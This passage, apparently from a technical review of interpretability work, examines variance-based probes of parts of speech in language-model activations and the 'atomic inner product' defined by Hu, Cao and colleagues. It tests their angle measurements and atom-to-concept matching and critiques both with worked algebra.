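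The high-variance axes did better in six of the eight models, but by at most 5.2 percentage points. The low-variance axes did better in the other two, both Qwen2.5 models. In all eight models, the same group did better when the probes used 5% or 20% of the axes. In Chinese, the low-variance axes did better in both models tested, with 46.2% against 41.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and 44.6% against 43.2% for Qwen3-4B. So information about parts of speech is spread over all the directions, with a small bias that depends on the model and the language.

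The paper's contrast between concepts and syntax also fits poorly with its choice of concepts, since 16 of the 27 are grammatical, such as verb forms and plurals. In the activations, verb forms lay in the low-variance directions about as much as concepts of meaning did (p = 0.73).

### The atomic inner product

All these tests use vocabulary statistics, even when applied to activations. Nguyen and Leng's SAND also uses them to whiten differences between prompts. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an inner product from the activations themselves, so that it can apply at any layer.

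They assume that each activation is a weighted sum of a few basic vectors, which they call atoms. The atomic inner product is one under which different atoms are perpendicular. They also give all atoms the same length, since they see no reason to treat any atom differently. If the atoms form a basis and are the columns of a matrix B, then an inner product u·Sv has to satisfy

BᵀSB = I, which gives S = (BBᵀ)⁻¹.

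This is the same algebra that gave M⁻¹ = GGᵀ for the causal inner product, with atoms in place of separable concepts.

The atoms are not yet known, so Hu and colleagues estimate BBᵀ separately for each layer by averaging kkᵀ over 100,000 activations k from Wikipedia text. The matrix kkᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries of k. The average is proportional to BBᵀ only if the product of any two different atoms' weights averages zero and all the weights have the same average square. In their first paper, the weights cannot be negative, so the product of two atoms' weights averages zero only if the atoms never occur together.

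| | Causal inner product | Atomic inner product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perpendicular by definition | Separable concepts | Different atoms |
| Statistics used | Word vectors, each token counted once | Activations on running text |
| Where it applies | Output of the network | Any layer |

Because the atomic inner product uses running text, it is sensitive to correlations that the causal one is meant to avoid. In the square four-word model, suppose the context vectors have entries of −1 or 1, half of the texts are about men, and all combinations of gender and language are equally common. Both inner products then make the context-side directions of gender and language perpendicular. If instead 80% of texts about men and 20% of texts about women are in French, with still half about men, the average of kkᵀ has rows (1, −0.6) and (−0.6, 1). The atomic inner product then gives the two directions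 a cosine of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The causal angle is still 90 degrees because the vocabulary has not changed.

Neither answer is wrong, because separability depends on which combinations of concepts are possible, while the atomic inner product depends on which ones occur in the text. If gender and language are correlated there, vectors that are perpendicular under the atomic rule may be mixtures of the two concepts.

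*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, extends the argument about coordinates to any layer of any neural network. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and the rest of the network first undoes this, the outputs stay the same but ordinary angles between activations change. Atomic angles stay the same because the average of kkᵀ changes along with the activations.

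This argument allows only linear changes. One could also add a fixed vector to every activation and have the rest of the network subtract it. The outputs would stay the same, but the average of kkᵀ would change, altering atomic angles. The result depends on which changes count as merely redescribing the network, as Yao and colleagues argued about cosines in general.

### Angles between activations

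To test the atomic inner product, Hu and colleagues took the names of 128 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They ran each name through 14 models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families and recorded the activation at the name's last token. They then measured the angle between the activations for every pair of names.

Under the ordinary dot product, the angles were centred well away from 90 degrees at every layer, because even unrelated names had similar activations. Under the atomic inner product, they were centred near 90 degrees in all the models. Hu and colleagues conclude that the atomic inner product captures the geometry, which the ordinary dot product distorts.

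Most of this correction follows from how the inner product is computed. After whitening with the average of kkᵀ, the activations have an average squared projection of 1 onto every direction of length 1. Their average projection onto any such direction therefore cannot exceed 1, so the average activation has a length of at most 1. The average dot product of two independently chosen activations is the squared length of this average activation, so it is also at most 1. The activations have an average squared length of d, the number of entries in each. The cosine between two activations should therefore average about 1/d or less, which is 0.0004 for Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304. This corresponds to an angle of almost exactly 90 degrees, whatever the activations represent.

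The calculation is exact only if the names and the Wikipedia passages give activations with the same statistics. The measured angles show that the statistics are similar enough for the correction to work, but not that the atomic inner product is better than subtracting the average activation, which would also remove a component that all activations share. The pairs with unusually small angles after the correction were closely related entities, which is a more informative result.

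Near-right angles between the atoms are also partly automatic. Hu and colleagues allow more atoms (n) than dimensions (d), so the atoms can't all be exactly perpendicular. If S is (BBᵀ)⁻¹ and all atoms have the same length under it, the squared cosines between one atom and all the others must sum to n/d − 1. With 9,216 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the sum is 3, which gives a typical cosine of about 0.018. Any 9,216 vectors that span the space and have equal lengths under the S computed from them would give the same typical cosine.

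In the later paper, Hu and colleagues studied how atoms relate to human concepts using HowNet, a database in which experts labelled words with basic units of meaning such as "bacteria" or "morning". They looked for atoms active on the same words that carried a given label. In Gemma-2-2B, the best single atom for a label had an average F1 score of 0.31. Combining an average of 62 atoms per label from different layers raised this to 0.81. About 1% of the labels needed only one atom.

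The search chose each combination to maximise the same F1 score, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the labels rather than from how the model organises meaning. The low scores for single atoms are harder to dismiss, because the search picked the best atom from any layer. Most of these human concepts do not correspond to a single atom, even though the atoms were close to perpendicular by the rule that defines them.
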